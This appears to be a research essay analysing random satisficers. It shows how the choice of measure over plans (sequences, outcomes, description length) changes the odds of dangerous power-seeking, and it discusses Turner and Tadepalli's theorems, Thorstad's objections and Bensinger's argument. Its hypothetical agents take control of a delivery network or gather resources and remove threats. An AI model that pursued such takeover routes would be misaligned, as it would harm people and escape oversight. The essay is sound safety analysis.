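MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose a different repair in *Moral Uncertainty*. They consider a person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct, where the theories give only a ranking of the options, not how much better one is than another. They recommend the Borda Rule, a voting method. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The person multiplies each score by their credence (degree of belief) in the theory and adds up the results.

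The philosopher Graham Oddie devised a case in which the rule goes wrong. A runaway train will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train so that it kills one person, or push a large man into its path. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, then pushing, then doing nothing. She has 30 per cent credence in a simple Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal, and 30 per cent in a sophisticated Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first, then flicking the switch, then pushing. Flicking the switch wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. But if she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, and these count as two options, doing nothing wins with 60 points to 50.

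MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord repair the rule by adding a probability measure over the options, an idea they credit to Owen Cotton-Barratt. An option's score is now the measure of the options below it minus the measure of those above it. If an option is split into several, they share its measure.

| Option | Counting three options | Counting the switch twice | Measure 1/3 each, before or after the split |
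|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 | 13⅓ |
| Flick the switch | 50 | 50 for each way | 16⅔ |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 | −30 |

This solves the problem of clones. It works for a random satisficer too, since nine variants that share the measure of the original safe plan leave the probability of danger at 1/2. The paper correctly notes that the repair works just as well with unequal measures. But the verdict can change with the measures. Let *a* be the measure of doing nothing and *c* the measure of pushing the man. Doing nothing then scores 20(1 − *a*), and flicking the switch scores 70*c* − 20*a*. The difference is 70*c* − 20, so Sophie should flick the switch if *c* is more than 2/7 and do nothing if it is less. Her choice between these two options therefore depends on the measure of a third, pushing the man, which she rejects either way.

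In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, by Muehlhauser (2014), MacAskill gave an intuitive example of one option being larger than another: drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with the left hand at 3 p.m. tomorrow. On any measure, the second can be no larger than the first, because it is part of the first. But this does not determine the relative sizes of options that don't contain one another, such as pushing a man and flicking a switch, or a safe plan and a dangerous one.

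One could try to measure an option by the number of bodily movements that would carry it out. But then a longer railing on the footbridge, with more places to push from, would increase *c* and could change the advice from doing nothing to flicking the switch, even though the railing's length has no moral bearing on the switch. Critics of the Borda Rule have raised the general worry that any measure one could define would make the answer depend on irrelevant facts about the situation.

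MacAskill also suggested in the interview that voting theorists might have overlooked the idea because it seems obvious that every candidate has the same size. One could instead give each candidate a share of the left–right political spectrum, so that a clone would split the original's share. The shares would then depend on the scale used to measure the spectrum, just as other measures depend on the choice of coordinate.

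Another choice is whether the measure covers only the available options or all conceivable ones. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively favour the available options. To measure over all conceivable options, Sophie would have to know what share of them ranks below flicking a switch, and they doubt that anyone could know this. But if the measure covers only the available options, removing one that she would never choose can change which of the others is best.

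A measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. In one example, the options below some option have measures of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. These measures are far from equal, because infinitely many equal measures can't add up to a finite positive total.

### Plans of unlimited length

An agent whose plans are finite strings of actions, with no limit on length, has infinitely many plans. They are still countable, meaning they can be listed as first, second, third and so on. An infinite fair lottery gives every entry on such a list the same chance. Wenmackers (2023) discusses this lottery in *Uniform probability in cosmology* because some theories of the early universe lead to infinitely many "pocket universes", and physicists want probabilities for them.

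Standard probability theory rules this lottery out. Its axiom of countable additivity requires the probabilities in an infinite list of incompatible events to add up to the probability that one of them happens, which here is 1. But the sum is infinite if every plan has the same positive probability, and zero if every plan has probability zero. A uniform draw of a moment within a minute is still possible, because no list can include every point in an interval.

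The simplest solution is to cap the length of plans. With ten actions available at each step, there are ten times as many plans of 1,000 steps as of 999. If the cap is 1,000 steps and every plan is acceptable, a uniform random draw gives a plan of exactly 1,000 steps about 90 per cent of the time and one of at least 999 steps about 99 per cent of the time. The cap therefore largely determines how long the agent's plan will be.

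Raising the cap does not always make the probability of danger converge. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and pressing either one flips a safety catch that starts off. A plan consists of one or more presses, and it is safe if the catch ends up on, which takes an odd number of presses. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> plans with *n* presses. With a cap of two presses, 4 of the 6 plans are dangerous. With a cap of three, 4 of 14 are, and with a cap of four, 20 of 30. The probability of danger is 2/3 for every even cap and approaches 1/3 for odd caps.

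The natural density of a set is the limit, when it exists, of the share of the first *n* entries in a list that belong to the set. The even numbers have density 1/2. Wenmackers points out that density depends on the order of the list, and that the usual order of the whole numbers is natural but still a choice. If there are infinitely many safe plans and infinitely many dangerous ones, listing them alternately gives the dangerous plans a density of 1/2. Listing two dangerous plans after each safe one gives them a density of 2/3, although every plan still appears exactly once.

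The probabilist Bruno de Finetti took the infinite lottery as a reason to give up countable additivity. If probabilities have to add up only across finitely many non-overlapping sets, every plan can have probability 0 while the whole set of plans has probability 1. Natural density behaves this way, but it is undefined for some sets, such as the dangerous plans for the two-button machine. Mathematicians can extend it to all sets, but in more than one way.

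An agent could not carry out such a lottery. There are only finitely many plans of up to a billion steps, so together they have probability zero, and the agent would be certain to draw a longer one. The same holds for any other length. But a program that always finishes and prints a plan gives each plan a definite probability, and these probabilities add up to 1.

Such a program must therefore heavily favour some plans over others, because any countably additive probability on an infinite list gives some finite set of plans at least 99 per cent of the total. Weighting plans by description length is one way to choose which plans these are.

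## Uniform over action sequences or over outcomes

An agent whose plans have a maximum length has a finite list of action sequences, which lead to a finite list of outcomes. A designer who asks for a uniform draw could mean either list. The two draws give the outcomes the same probabilities only if every acceptable outcome is reached by the same number of sequences. They differ most when a dangerous plan can end in many different outcomes and the safe plans all end in the same one.

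### A game of ten moves

Suppose an agent has to get a parcel delivered and has ten moves, each either left or right, which gives it 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sequences. If the first move is right, the parcel is delivered in the ordinary way and the other nine moves make no difference, so 512 sequences lead to a single outcome. If the first six moves are all left, the agent takes control of the whole delivery network, and its last four moves determine how it runs the network, so 16 sequences lead to 16 different outcomes. The parcel arrives in all 16, so they are all acceptable, but the takeover does serious harm that the utility function does not include. In the other 496 sequences, which start with a left and have a right somewhere in the next five moves, the parcel never leaves.

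| What the agent draws uniformly | Dangerous entries | Safe entries | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An acceptable sequence | 16 | 512 | 1/32 | 3% |
| An acceptable outcome | 16 | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| A kind of outcome, "ordinary" or "control" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The agent's goal, threshold and abilities are the same in each row, and there is a reason to use each draw. We can draw from action sequences because the agent's program carries out a sequence of moves, or from outcomes because the utility function assigns values to outcomes. We can also draw from just two options, delivering the parcel and taking over the network, because most people would describe the agent's options that way.

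The gap grows with the length of the game. Suppose the agent has 20 moves, six lefts still give it control, and each way of making the remaining 14 moves leads to a different outcome. There are 16,384 control sequences and 524,288 ordinary ones, so an agent that draws uniformly from the acceptable sequences still takes control 3 per cent of the time. But there are 16,384 control outcomes and only one ordinary outcome, so an agent that draws uniformly from the outcomes takes control 99.994 per cent of the time. Each extra move doubles the number of both kinds of sequence, but adds outcomes only for an agent that has control.

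### How far apart two measures can be

A designer who can't decide between two measures can still limit how much the choice matters. Let m and m′ be two measures on the acceptable plans. On a finite list, the density of m′ relative to m at a plan is the plan's weight under m′ divided by its weight under m. Suppose that this density lies between two positive numbers *a* and *b* for every acceptable plan. Write D for the dangerous acceptable plans and S for the safe ones. Adding up the weights in each set gives

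*a* m(D) ≤ m′(D) ≤ *b* m(D)

*a* m(S) ≤ m′(S) ≤ *b* m(S)

The odds under m′ are as large as possible when m′(D) is at its upper limit and m′(S) at its lower limit, and as small as possible in the opposite case. Therefore

(*a*/*b*) · m(D)/m(S) ≤ m′(D)/m′(S) ≤ (*b*/*a*) · m(D)/m(S)

So the odds of danger under the two measures differ by a factor of at most *b*/*a*. The same proof works on a continuum, with integrals of the density in place of sums. Multiplying either measure by a constant changes *a* and *b* by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

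In the ten-move game, the uniform measure over sequences gives the ordinary outcome weight 512 and each control outcome weight 1. The uniform measure over outcomes gives all 17 weight 1. The second measure's density relative to the first is 1/512 for the ordinary outcome and 1 for the others, so the odds of a dangerous outcome can differ by a factor of at most 512. They differ by exactly that factor, from 1/32 to 16, because the density is lowest on every safe outcome and highest on every dangerous one.

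Usually the difference is smaller. The odds differ by exactly the average density over the dangerous plans divided by the average density over the safe plans, both taken under m. Suppose a measure gives each sequence that ends in a right three times the weight of one that ends in a left. The density varies by a factor of three, but half of the control sequences and half of the ordinary ones end in a right, so the odds stay at 1/32. For the plans that spend between 1 and 1,000,000 units, the density of a uniform draw of the reciprocal relative to a uniform draw of the amount varies by a factor of a trillion, while the odds of danger differ by a factor of a million.

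To apply the bound to sequences and outcomes, a designer needs to know only the largest and smallest numbers of sequences that lead to any one acceptable outcome. If these are 10,000 and 10, the odds differ by a factor of at most 1,000. If the odds are one in a million under the sequence measure, they are then at most about one in a thousand under the outcome measure. But the designer still needs an estimate of the odds under at least one of the measures, and the bound fails if the density can be zero, which happens when one measure gives no probability to a safe plan that the other includes.

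### Random moves and random destinations

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, has used the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, to contrast the two draws. If Pac-Man makes every move at random, a ghost will probably eat him early on while he bumps into walls. If he instead picks one of the game's possible final states at random and navigates to it, he will probably have to survive long enough to finish the first level. In Turner's explanation, preparatory steps such as survival form a bottleneck that few random sequences of moves get through, even though most final states lie beyond it.

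Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. They also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five possible first actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose the player will die unless they go down the ladder at once. If they draw uniformly from the actions, they die 80 per cent of the time. If they instead draw uniformly from the screens that could be showing after 1,000 steps, and then act so as to reach the chosen one, they nearly always go down the ladder, because almost all of those screens require survival. They also nearly always leave the first room, since there are far more combinations of points, items and surroundings outside it than inside.

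How easily rewards can redirect an agent may depend on its skill. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores the game well and is probably much easier to redirect. They speculate that algorithms often seem impressive because people can steer them from one kind of final outcome to another.

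A random satisficer doesn't quite match either player. It knows which plans are acceptable, so it doesn't move blindly, but it doesn't have to choose a destination first. Even a very skilled agent can draw uniformly from the acceptable sequences. In the ten-move game, such an agent takes control 3 per cent of the time, although it could have reached any of the 17 acceptable outcomes.

### Fixed moves and the condition of success

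A satisficer that draws action sequences at random discards the plans that fail, so its safety depends on how elaborate a dangerous plan is compared with a safe one that also succeeds. Random moves rarely do anything elaborate, but that alone does not make drawing sequences safe.

Suppose a route to some result fixes *k* of the ten moves and leaves the others free. It contains 2<sup>10−*k*</sup> sequences, so random moves follow it with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Each further fixed move halves this weight, much as each extra bit does when an agent weights plans by the length of their description. If the only safe route fixes *s* moves and the only dangerous one fixes *d*, the odds of danger are

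2<sup>−*d*</sup> / 2<sup>−*s*</sup> = 2<sup>*s*−*d*</sup>

In the original game the ordinary route fixes one move and the control route fixes six, so the odds of taking control rather than making the ordinary delivery are 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 1/32, however long the game is. Suppose the job becomes harder, so that the ordinary delivery needs eight particular moves, beginning with a right. Only four sequences then deliver the parcel that way, while 16 still take control, so the probability of taking control rises to 16/20, or 80 per cent.

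| Moves that the ordinary route fixes | Ordinary sequences | Chance that ten random moves succeed | Chance that ten random moves take control | Danger among the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 51.6% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 4 | 64 | 7.8% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 16 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 94% |

An engineer who tested the system with random moves would see the same low rate of takeovers in every row, from the easy job to the hard one. But the satisficer's chance of taking control rises from 3 to 94 per cent, because ordinary successes become rarer while takeovers do not. In the last row, each acceptable outcome has exactly one sequence, so drawing uniformly over sequences gives the same probabilities as drawing uniformly over outcomes.

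The more actions there are to choose from at each step, the more each fixed move reduces a route's weight. If there are ten actions per step and the safe route fixes two more moves than the dangerous one, the odds of danger are 100 to 1. The weights of separate routes to the same kind of result add up, so ten dangerous routes that each fix *d* moves make the odds of danger ten times what they would be with one.

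Whether the sequence measure protects people thus depends on the task. For an easy task, the ordinary route probably fixes far fewer moves than any plan for gaining control. For a very demanding task, the shortest way to success might begin with gaining control, since an agent in charge of the network can correct mistakes that would otherwise ruin the plan. Raising the threshold tends to make the second case more likely, because it rules out the easy plans that fix few moves.

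The result also depends on how the agent uses its knowledge of what succeeds. An agent that draws whole sequences until one succeeds chooses uniformly among the acceptable ones. A planning program might instead build a sequence one move at a time, drawing each move uniformly from those that leave success possible. In the original game, its first move is equally likely to be a right or a left. After a left, it must make five more lefts, since any right would be a dead end, so it takes control with probability 1/2. In the harder version, if the ordinary route is eight rights, the probability is again 1/2, because the seven moves after the first are also fixed. Fixed moves make a route less likely only if the program could otherwise draw the alternatives and fail. This program never draws a dead end, so lengthening the control route doesn't make the program less likely to take control.

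### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli argue that random satisficers tend to end up in the larger of two sets of outcomes. Their satisficer draws uniformly from the acceptable members of a finite set C of outcome lotteries. In the ten-move game, every outcome is certain once the agent has chosen it, so the draw is uniform over acceptable outcomes and the probability of danger is 16/17.

The theorem compares the satisficer's behaviour across a utility function's orbit, which is the set of functions obtained by reassigning its utilities among the outcomes in every possible way. For example, if the utilities 10, 5 and 0 go to three outcomes, the orbit has six members. Suppose that a set Y of lotteries contains *n* copies of a smaller set X. Each copy must be the result of swapping some outcomes in X in pairs, and the swap must leave the other copies, and C as a whole, unchanged. Then in every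 orbit, the utility functions that make the satisficer more likely to pick from Y than from X are at least *n* times as numerous as those that make it more likely to pick from X.

Suppose the satisficer is more likely to pick from X than from Y under some utility function. If we swap the utilities of X with those of one of its copies in Y, their probabilities also swap, because the satisficer considers only expected utilities. The satisficer is then more likely to pick from Y than from X. Doing this separately for each copy gives *n* utility functions that favour Y.

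These *n* functions are all different. Exchanging X with one copy gives that copy X's old probability, which was greater than the total probability of Y. The other copies keep their old probabilities, so that copy is now more probable than any of them. Exchanges with two different copies therefore can't produce the same utility function. An exchange is also reversible, so the same exchange never turns two different functions into the same one. Each function that favours X therefore has at least *n* partners of its own that favour Y.

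This proof also works for agents that do not look for the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli obtain the same result for agents that maximize expected utility, minimize it, follow the Boltzmann model, or draw several options and keep the best. The result holds for any rule whose choices depend only on expected utilities. They call such rules retargetable, because changing the utility function redirects them from one set of outcomes to another. A rule that always picks the same action is not retargetable. Since staying alive or gaining power usually makes more outcomes available, they conclude that retargetable agents tend to seek power.

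Having more options is not enough by itself. Swapping outcomes cannot turn a certainty into a gamble. So if the ordinary plan guarantees one outcome and every control plan is a gamble, none of the control plans is a copy of the ordinary plan, however many there are.

### What the theorem counts

The theorem counts the utility functions under which each set is more probable than the other, regardless of the margin. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with Pac-Man and three outcomes: the ghost eats him, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. Here Y contains the two fruits and X the ghost, so *n* is 2. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, two of the three outcomes are acceptable. In two of the six assignments in the orbit, the ghost has utility 0, and the satisficer certainly picks a fruit. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are acceptable, and the satisficer picks each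 with probability 1/2. The theorem holds because two assignments favour the fruits and none favours the ghost, and 2 is at least twice 0, even though the satisficer is as likely to die as to live in the other four.

With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so four assignments make a fruit certain and two make death certain. With a threshold of 0, every assignment gives the ghost probability 1/3. At every other threshold, the ghost's probability averaged over the six assignments is also 1/3. Averaged over its whole orbit, a satisficer of this kind picks each outcome with equal probability, because reassigning the utilities in every possible way and drawing uniformly over outcomes both treat the outcomes alike.

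The count of outcomes thus enters the theorem twice, in the satisficer's draw and in the number of copies. Changing the draw can reverse the conclusion. In the ten-move game, treat failure as a single outcome, so that there are 18 in all, and give failure utility 0 and the rest utility 1. The orbit has 18 members, one for each outcome that can have utility 0. If the agent draws uniformly over acceptable outcomes, control is more probable than the ordinary outcome in all 18. If it draws uniformly over acceptable sequences, 512 sequences lead to the ordinary outcome when it is acceptable and at most 16 lead to control, so control is more probable only in the member where the ordinary outcome has utility 0.

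Turner and Tadepalli also prove their result for a quantilizer, which draws from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution, but only if the base distribution is uniform over outcome lotteries. They conjecture that it holds for other base distributions P as long as every lottery in the larger set is at least as probable as every lottery in the smaller one:

min P(*y*), for *y* in Y ≥ max P(*x*), for *x* in X

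For a random satisficer that draws in proportion to P, the exchange argument works under this condition, at least when each exchange leaves all the other outcomes in place. The outcomes in the copy weigh at least as much as those in X, so the copy becomes at least as probable, relative to the other options, as X was. Likewise, X becomes at most as probable as the copy was. A quantilizer is harder to analyse. P determines how many outcomes fit into the best fraction *q*, so the exchange can also move the quantilizer's cut-off.

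The condition is strict. If P comes from random moves in the ten-move game, the ordinary outcome has probability 1/2 and each control outcome 1/1,024, so the condition fails by a factor of 512. It still fails by a factor of four when the ordinary route fixes eight moves, although the satisficer's danger is then 80 per cent. It holds only when the ordinary route fixes all ten. The conjecture compares outcomes one at a time, but the danger depends on their total probability, and many improbable dangerous outcomes can together be more probable than one fairly probable safe outcome.

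### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that theorems of this kind give little support to the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity. In Thorstad's reconstruction, the argument from power-seeking needs the strong premise that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that the theorems, including those in Turner and Tadepalli's paper, prove weaker claims, for instance that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown. Keeping options open need not harm anyone. The control outcomes in the ten-move game are dangerous because the example stipulates it, and no theorem about the number of outcomes could have established that.

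The 2024 paper also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. The theorems show that any desirable reward function has many undesirable rearrangements, but the question is what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. The claim that choosing well is hard needs a separate argument. Thorstad adds that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but have only a simple psychology, with little moral understanding or motivation.

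Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), develops the point about rearrangements. Thorstad mainly criticizes a 2021 theorem by Turner and co-authors about agents that choose optimally, but expects many of the criticisms to apply to the theorems that build on it. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of these values, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead.

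Thorstad doubts this and compares the agent with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values is a rearrangement, but it isn't plausible that the person could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a capable system with reasonable training data may learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, however many ways there are to disempower it.

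Turner and Tadepalli had offered part of an answer. They speculate that different rewards in training would give a system different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. On that view, a rearranged reward function describes a system that a slightly different training run might have produced. But they do not show how likely such a run is, and they say their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents. They also list cases in which the results are not worrying, including agents whose goals match human interests and rules that one can retarget only over actions, not over final outcomes. They consider such rules less useful in practice.

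The objection about rearrangements is convincing against any inference from "most utility functions" to "probably". It is weaker against the ten-move game, where the utility function is fixed. In that game, an agent with exactly the goal its designer intended, a delivered parcel, takes control 94 per cent of the time if it draws uniformly over acceptable outcomes. The moral learning that Thorstad is optimistic about would help, because an agent that gave enough weight to the harm of a takeover would not find the control plans acceptable. But a random satisficer is supposed to be safe even when the utility function misses some harm.

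### Dreamland

Thorstad's other main objection concerns how outcomes are counted. In the 2021 model, shutdown is one state that leads only to itself, so it offers few options. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of what the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there at least as much as going anywhere else.

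Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If one accepts that most agents would retire to Dreamland, the threat is easy to remedy. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them alike, then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, and the original argument that they would avoid shutdown relied on that number too.

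A random satisficer can't take the second way out, because it counts states separately even when it values them equally. Suppose that after an ordinary delivery the agent can idle in any of 512 harmless ways, and that each counts as a separate, acceptable outcome. An agent that draws uniformly over acceptable outcomes then takes control with probability 16/528, or 3 per cent, down from 94. Adding harmless outcomes in this way works only if the designer can recognize them and the program draws from the enlarged list. It would fail if the program made similar outcomes share their weight.

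Turner defends the first option in *MDPs are not subjective*, which deals with a similar relabelling. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. Someone might suggest that the game-over screen after a red ghost catches Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex states, where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. Turner accepts that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, since dying would open up so many choices. But it would also mean that somebody could write reward functions that distinguish all those versions of the screen, and nobody can. Turner therefore treats the number of states as a fact about how a particular agent encodes the world, so a claim about it can be false.

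Turner's reply implies that an agent, once built, has a definite list of outcomes. For a random satisficer, this is the list its program draws from, and anyone can count its entries. But this doesn't settle which encoding a designer should build. One program might store the delivered parcel as a single state, while another might also store the time of delivery, the route and the driver's name.

An outcome may also include the moves that led to it. If a log records every move, the 512 ordinary sequences end in 512 different states, and a uniform draw over outcomes is the same as a uniform draw over sequences. Turner has agreed that the tendency to preserve options disappears for goals spread evenly over such logs, but considers the log a special case because it is assumed to keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. A security camera could not do that, because a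 destroyed agent no longer affects what the camera sees. In the ten-move game, however, nothing destroys the agent after an ordinary delivery. The agent still has nine moves to make, so a camera that kept its footage would be enough to turn one ordinary outcome into 512.

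## Weighting plans by the length of their description

In the ten-move game, every extra move that a route fixes halves the chance that random moves follow it. A designer can apply the same rule to descriptions by writing plans as strings of 0s and 1s in some language. A plan with a description of ℓ bits gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and the agent draws acceptable plans in proportion to these weights. The acceptable plans with the shortest descriptions are then the most probable, however many moves they take. The length of a description depends on the language, so the weights do too, although simplicity looks like a less arbitrary basis for a measure than a coordinate or a list.

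### Spelling out a plan with a coin

If every string of bits described a plan, the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2<sup>ℓ</sup> strings of length ℓ together weigh 1 for every ℓ. The usual remedy is a prefix-free language, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. For example, a language could have the four descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111. An agent can draw one by tossing a coin for each bit and stopping as soon as the bits form a complete description. It gets 0 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, and 110 and 111 with probability 1/8 each.

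In any prefix-free language, a description of ℓ bits comes up in this way with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. No run of tosses can complete two descriptions, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. If the plan is unacceptable, the agent starts again.

One can make a language prefix-free by putting the length of each description in front of it, which makes the descriptions only slightly longer. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, use a code of this kind that lengthens a string of *n* bits by at most 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 2 bits. A description of 1,000 bits therefore grows by at most about 22 bits.

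### The universal measure

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ray Solomonoff, Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin developed a version of this weighting in which the language is a programming language. A description of a plan is any program that prints the plan and stops. A plan to move left a billion times has a very short description, while a billion moves chosen by coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than a billion bits. The weight of a plan *x* on a computer U is

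P<sub>U</sub>(*x*) = sum of 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup> over all programs *p* that make U print *x*

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. The computer has to be universal, which means that it can run the programs of any other computer once it has suitable instructions. I will call P<sub>U</sub> the universal measure on U.

The length of the shortest such program is the plan's Kolmogorov complexity, K<sub>U</sub>(*x*). A plan's weight is within a constant factor of 2<sup>−K<sub>U</sub>(*x*)</sup>, so the weight depends mostly on the length of its shortest program.

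This measure works even when there are infinitely many plans, since every plan has a positive weight and the total is finite. It also gives every plan at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any lottery a programmer could write would give it. Suppose a program draws plans by tossing coins and gives plan *x* the probability Q(*x*). Some fixed string of bits makes U run that program on the tosses that follow. If the string has *k* bits, it comes up with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so P<sub>U</sub>(*x*) is at least 2<sup>−*k*</sup> Q(*x*) for every plan.

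No agent can draw from the universal measure exactly, however. The tosses may produce a program that runs forever, and no general method recognizes all such programs. An agent that gives up after a time limit draws from a different measure, which depends on the limit. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable either, even to within a constant, as Bauwens and colleagues point out.

### Translators

The main result about the choice of language is the invariance theorem, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits to Kolmogorov's work of 1965. Solomonoff had published essentially the same result in 1964. Let U and V be two universal computers. There is a string *t*, the translator, such that U prints the same thing when given *t* followed by a program *p* as V prints when given *p* alone. Putting *t* in front of V's shortest program for a plan gives a program for U, so

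K<sub>U</sub>(*x*) ≤ K<sub>V</sub>(*x*) + |*t*|

The translator is the same for every plan, so its length does not depend on *x*. Translating all of V's programs for *x* in this way, and not just the shortest, gives

P<sub>U</sub>(*x*) ≥ 2<sup>−|*t*|</sup> P<sub>V</sub>(*x*)

A second translator, *t*′, lets V run U's programs and gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. The density of V's measure relative to U's therefore lies between 2<sup>−|*t*′|</sup> and 2<sup>|*t*|</sup>. By the earlier bound on odds, the odds of danger in the two languages differ by a factor of at most 2<sup>|*t*| + |*t*′|</sup>.

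| Length of the two translators together | Largest factor between the odds |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 |
| 40 bits | about 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 400 bits | about 10<sup>120</sup> |
| 20,000 bits | more than 10<sup>6,000</sup> |

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick a language in a non-arbitrary way, but expected the complexities measured in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. In 1977 Levin gave a concrete construction and thought that in one version the constant might not exceed several tens of bits. Levin also warned that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a constant of some tens of bits is tolerable. Complexity appears in an exponent in the odds of danger, so the same limit applies there.

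Very small languages have short interpreters. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) presented compact interpreters for two minimal languages, and Bauwens and colleagues give the length of a later one as 425 bits. For everyday programming languages, they suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on what they call a rough analogy with the few kilobytes that a Pascal interpreter could occupy on an early home computer.

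The theorem is more reassuring for prediction than for a single draw. When a predictor based on the universal measure repeatedly guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, its total number of errors is bounded by a multiple of the sequence's complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that a change of language therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant, which matters less as the sequence grows. A random satisficer draws one plan, so the constant becomes a factor in the odds, and no later data can reduce it.

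### One safe plan and sixteen dangerous ones

The following example has 17 acceptable plans, like the 17 acceptable outcomes of the ten-move game. One plan is safe and 16 are dangerous. Language A has a short expression for the safe plan, and language B has a short expression for the step that all the dangerous plans share.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 2 bits, weight 1/4 | 4 bits, weight 1/16 |
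| Each dangerous plan | 7 bits, weight 1/128 | 5 bits, weight 1/32 |
| All 16 dangerous plans | weight 1/8 | weight 1/2 |
| Odds of danger | 1/2 | 8 |
| Probability of danger | 1/3 | 8/9 |

Both sets of lengths are possible in a prefix-free language, since the weights add up to 3/8 in A and 9/16 in B, which are both below 1. The odds differ 16-fold between A and B, although no description changes in length by more than two bits. From A to B, the safe plan's weight falls by a factor of four and each dangerous plan's weight rises by a factor of four.

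If A and B are full programming languages and these are the shortest descriptions, a translator that lets A run B's programs must be at least 2 bits long, because the dangerous plan takes 7 bits in A and 5 in B. The safe plan gives the same minimum for the translator in the other direction. Two 2-bit translators would be enough to allow a 16-fold difference, and real translators are far longer.

A language can also be rigged to make a chosen string probable. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup> on any ordinary computer. Müller defines a computer that prints this string when the input is 0 and passes whatever follows a 1 to the ordinary computer. The new computer is still universal, but the string now has a probability of more than 1/2.

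If the string is a dangerous acceptable plan, this computer makes danger more likely than safety, since all the safe plans together have to share the other half of the probability. If the computer instead prints the dangerous plan unless the input begins with ten 1s, the safe plans share less than 1/1,024 of the total, and the probability of danger is more than 99.9 per cent. Replacing the dangerous plan with a safe one reduces the probability of danger to less than 0.1 per cent.

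Nobody would write such a language by accident, but people do add short commands for things they do often. Bauwens and colleagues show how to modify a language so that each of a hundred chosen operations adds at most ten bits to a description, while no other description grows by more than ten bits. A network operator who added a command for taking direct control of every router would unintentionally shorten the dangerous plans for delivering a parcel.

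### Bensinger's random plan

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that can be written down, "weighted by length, in any extant formal language". We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger concludes that, whichever of these languages is used, pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

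The argument has three premises. First, the goal is so hard that success usually requires enough knowledge and technological capability to do many other dangerous things. Second, almost regardless of the goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Third, people's bodies, food, water, air and sunlight are resources, and people could threaten the plan, for instance by building a rival superintelligence.

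Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not. On this view, the danger comes from the task rather than from anything peculiar to the agent carrying it out. One commenter on the post agreed with this emphasis, calling the usefulness of resources for most goals a property of the space of problems, not of agents.

In the imagined draw, a random satisficer picks among the plans that succeed, giving more weight to plans with shorter descriptions. One reader of the post objected that success alone does not favour lethal plans in such a draw. A plan that takes over the world may succeed more reliably than a harmless plan that works, but it may also take longer to describe, which would lower its weight.

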